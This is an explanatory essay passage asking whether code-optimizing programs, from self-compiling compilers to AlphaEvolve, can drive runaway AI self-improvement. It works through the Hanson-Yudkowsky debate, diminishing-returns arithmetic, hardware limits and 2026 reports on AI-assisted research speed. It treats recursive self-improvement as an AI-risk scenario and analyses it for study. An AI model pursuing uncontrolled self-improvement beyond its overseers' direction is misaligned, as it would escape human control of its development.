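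All these choices are much easier to make before release than after. LLVM's licence gives everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and change the code, so once DeepMind's sorting routines were in the library, the company could no longer choose who would benefit from them.

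## Why did faster code not lead to runaway self-improvement?

A program that searches for faster code could in principle speed up its own next search. Most such programs gained little or nothing this way because they hardly use the code they improve. ATLAS spent its one to two hours of installation compiling and timing small routines, and a faster matrix multiplication doesn't make a C compiler faster. AlphaDev's neural network ran on Google's TPUs, which gain almost nothing from a better sort on ordinary processors. A compiler is a better candidate for speeding itself up because it is also a program that needs compiling.

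### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose a compiler whose machine code is unoptimized takes 28 minutes to compile its own source code. The result is an optimized copy that does the same job in 10 minutes. When this second copy compiles the source code, it runs faster than the first but follows the same rules, so the third copy is identical to the second and also takes 10 minutes. GCC's standard build process relies on this. It makes three copies of the compiler in turn and reports an error if the second and third differ.

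Someone has to change the source code to get any further. *Compiler Quest*, a guide to building a compiler from almost nothing, compares the process to a role-playing game. The programmer adds a few features, compiles the compiler to "gain a level", and finds the next features easier to write.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, used the self-compiling compiler as an example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The two argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how likely AI was to suddenly become far more capable (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself could advance very quickly, but he didn't think a compiler could. He wrote in *...Recursion, Magic* (2008) that a compiler's improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

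He allowed for one exception. A compiler might have more possible optimizations to try than it has time for, so that it stops at a deadline and uses whatever it has found. A faster copy would then get through more of them. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. If *g* is the total gain after a given round, the gain after the next one is

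$$g_{\text{next}} = 0.2\,(1 + g)$$

If a compiler gains 20% in the first round and each later round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the total gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. More generally, if the first gain is *k* and each later round adds *k* times the previous gain, the total approaches *k*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is less than 1. A compiler that gained 50% in the first round would end up twice as fast. The total would grow without limit only if *k* were 1 or more.

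Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and it probably overestimates later gains, since a search usually finds the easy improvements first. Real values of *k* are also much smaller than 0.2. The best inlining rule that Magellan found for speed made the Clang compiler only 0.61% faster. By this formula, feeding that gain back into the search would raise the total to 0.614%.

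### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), compares the compiler to a person who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The person's income rises once and then stays at $100,500. If someone instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the savings grow by 4% a year and reach about $219,000 after 20 years.

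Yudkowsky proposed telling the two cases apart by imagining a sudden boost and asking whether it would raise the later rate of progress. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years later or earlier would change the doubling time for computing power from 18 months to perhaps 17 or 19, even though chip engineers use computers to design better computers. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could use many old machines together.

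As an illustration rather than a forecast, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Their first doubling of chip speed would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5. Without physical limits, the infinite series of doublings would take 36 months.

Hanson questioned both the numbers and the definition. Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives its user about a 10% advantage on various problems. Hanson asked whether office workers with modern computer tools were really only 10% more productive than those of 1950, even "at the task of creating better computer tools." Yudkowsky replied that he was concerned only with improvements that people could reinvest in making still better tools, and that most office work didn't qualify.

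Hanson also pointed out that several things can encourage one another's growth in a loop without the growth accelerating. He called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out what even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop can stall when its returns are flat or bounded, and said this is why self-optimizing compilers don't take off.

Hanson's objections therefore don't undermine the compiler example. They concern what happens when a system improves the abilities it uses for research, which has few historical precedents. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the central issue, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. There are several reasons to expect these returns to be low for code search.

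### The hardware ceiling

A processor can do only so many arithmetic operations per second. If a kernel already runs at 80% of that peak, even perfect code for the same arithmetic could be only

$$\frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25$$

times as fast. The kernel may have gained much more on the way there. Going from 10% of the peak to 40% makes it four times as fast, and going from 40% to 80% doubles its speed again. After that, no searcher can find another doubling, however good it is. PHiPAC's matrix routines reached around 90% of the peak on several workstations in 1997, which left room for a factor of 1.11. The gain for the whole program is smaller still. By Amdahl's law, if the kernel at 80% takes up nine-tenths of the running time, perfecting it would make the program 1.22 times as fast.

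A search can get around the hardware's ceiling by finding a method that needs less arithmetic, as TASO does when it replaces one series of tensor operations with another. But these savings also run out once the program uses the method that needs the least arithmetic. A new processor raises the ceiling, but code tuned for the old one often runs inefficiently on it. Part of the next search's gain therefore only recovers lost efficiency and doesn't add to the previous gain.

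### Running out of candidates

A tuner that has timed all 144 combinations of loop order, tile size and compiler setting has found the best of them, so making the tuner a thousand times faster would only produce the same answer sooner.

Improvements become rare long before a search has tried every candidate. If it tests candidates in random order, the 1,000th is as likely as any of the previous ones to be the fastest so far, so its chance of beating them all is 1 in 1,000. On average, the first 1,000 trials produce about 7.5 records, counting the first trial as one, and the next 1,000 produce about 0.7. If faster code lets the search run 2,000 trials in the time it took to run 1,000, it will therefore find less than one further improvement on average, and that improvement may be tiny.

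Most search programs do better than random choice because they learn from their results, but they also have diminishing returns. When Halide's 2019 autoscheduler had three hours per program instead of ten minutes, the code it produced ran only about 1.2 times as fast.

Faster computing helps even less when a superoptimizer tries every sequence of instructions. With 100 choices at each position, making the search *s* times as fast lengthens the programs it can cover in the same time by

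$$\frac{\log s}{\log 100}$$

instructions. Doubling the speed adds 0.15 of an instruction, and a speedup of 1.25 times adds 0.05. It would take 21 speedups of 1.25 times, one after another, to cover one more instruction, and a kernel at 80% of the hardware's peak has room for only one.

STOKE and AlphaDev avoid part of this problem by sampling. Even so, a processor 1.25 times as fast would have cut AlphaDev's search for a five-number sort from about 17.5 hours to 14, too small a gain to make searching for much longer programs practical.

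### How fast compilers have improved

Compilers have been compiling themselves for decades, so their history is a rough test of whether such gains build up. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a claim now called Proebsting's law. He reasoned that if optimized code runs about four times as fast as unoptimized code, then about 36 years of compiler research had produced two doublings.

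Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the factor of four on a workstation with an Alpha processor and a standard set of programs. He put the start of compiler research at 1955, which makes the period 45 years:

| | Speedup from optimization | Average gain per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 4 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| Programs that mostly use whole numbers | 3.3 | 2.7% | 26 years |
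| Programs that mostly use fractional numbers | 8.1 | 4.8% | 15 years |

The yearly gains and doubling times here are calculated from the speedups. Scott's own yearly figures are slightly higher, at 2.8% and 4.9%. In the last row, two scientific programs that ran about 17 times as fast with optimization raise the average, and the median is 5.9. One of the whole-number programs was gcc itself, which ran 2.8 times as fast. The example of the self-compiling compiler uses this ratio. Scott estimates that hardware improved by about 60% a year over the same period.

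The method probably understates what compilers contribute, because the C compiler in the test made some improvements even with optimization turned off. Comparing an old compiler with a new one measures progress more directly. A 2022 blog post, *On Proebsting's Law*, which has the same title as Scott's paper, did this with versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 1.5 times over that period. Code from the newer version was mostly 10 to 20% faster, and slightly slower on a few tasks. The post suggests, half-jokingly, that compilers now double computing power every 50 years.

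This experiment took one evening and tested only one graphics library, which its developers had already tuned carefully, so other programs may have gained more. It also measured the compilers' own speed. LLVM's developers had added so much analysis that the 2020 version took 2.2 times as long to compile the library with optimization. Any speedup LLVM gained from better compilation of its own code was far too small to offset the extra work.

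### What would let the gains build up

These limits would be weaker for a searcher that could improve its own method. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, could do this to some extent. It designed things using rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it had other rules for inventing and revising rules, including themselves. EURISKO worked on chip design and designed fleets for the war game Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a person before.

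EURISKO eventually stopped finding useful changes to itself, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space. Lenat had a different theory, which led him to start Cyc, a project to supply a computer with large amounts of knowledge. On either account, EURISKO could rewrite its own method, but its revisions didn't make it good enough at finding better methods to keep the process going.

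A search tool could also add new kinds of program to its search space, or move to another kernel once it can't make the current one any faster. In most autotuners and superoptimizers, people make both changes. Experts had to write new routines before ATLAS could use the Pentium 4's vector instructions, and engineers decided that AlphaDev should work on sorting.

A search program could use the computing time it saves to improve its own search. ATLAS can't, because a second hour of tuning uses the same list of options as the first. A system that relies on a trained model can benefit more, because extra computing time can go into training a better model.

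### AlphaEvolve as a test case

AlphaEvolve comes closer to meeting these conditions than the older tools. Its search isn't limited to a fixed set of options, and it cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that writes its candidate programs.

There is also some evidence that better models search more effectively. Magellan, which uses AlphaEvolve, beat LLVM's inlining rule for speed only after a newer Gemini model started from the best rule an older one had found.

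A 1% saving in training time can explain very little of the difference between two generations of Gemini. If Google spent all the saved time on more training, it could train for about 1% longer. Even on the generous assumption that AlphaEvolve's next saving grew in the same proportion, it would rise only from 1% to 1.01%.

Speeding up the same kernel can't keep saving time either. After the change, it took up just over 4% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would save no more than that. Further progress depends on finding other targets. If AlphaEvolve found a new 1% saving every month for a year, the same computers could do about 13% more training. These gains would compound, but at a steady rate. For the process to run away, each new model would have to find larger savings, or find them sooner, by enough to outweigh the loss of the easy targets. People also still have to choose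 the problem and supply a reliable test, and each full round has to wait for a new model to finish training.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

General-purpose models can help with much more of AI research than just kernels, so their effect could be far larger. The evidence on its size is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

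Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident in an interview that came out on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true if AI speeds up some tasks while others, such as waiting for experiments to finish, still limit the overall pace. But the October finding is better evidence of the size of the effect, at least up to October, because it came from a formal assessment of the whole process.

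METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to a summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Taken at face value, this means the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one without that help. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

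Even a doubled pace could be a one-time gain, like Yudkowsky's bond, if later models don't raise it further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because, METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
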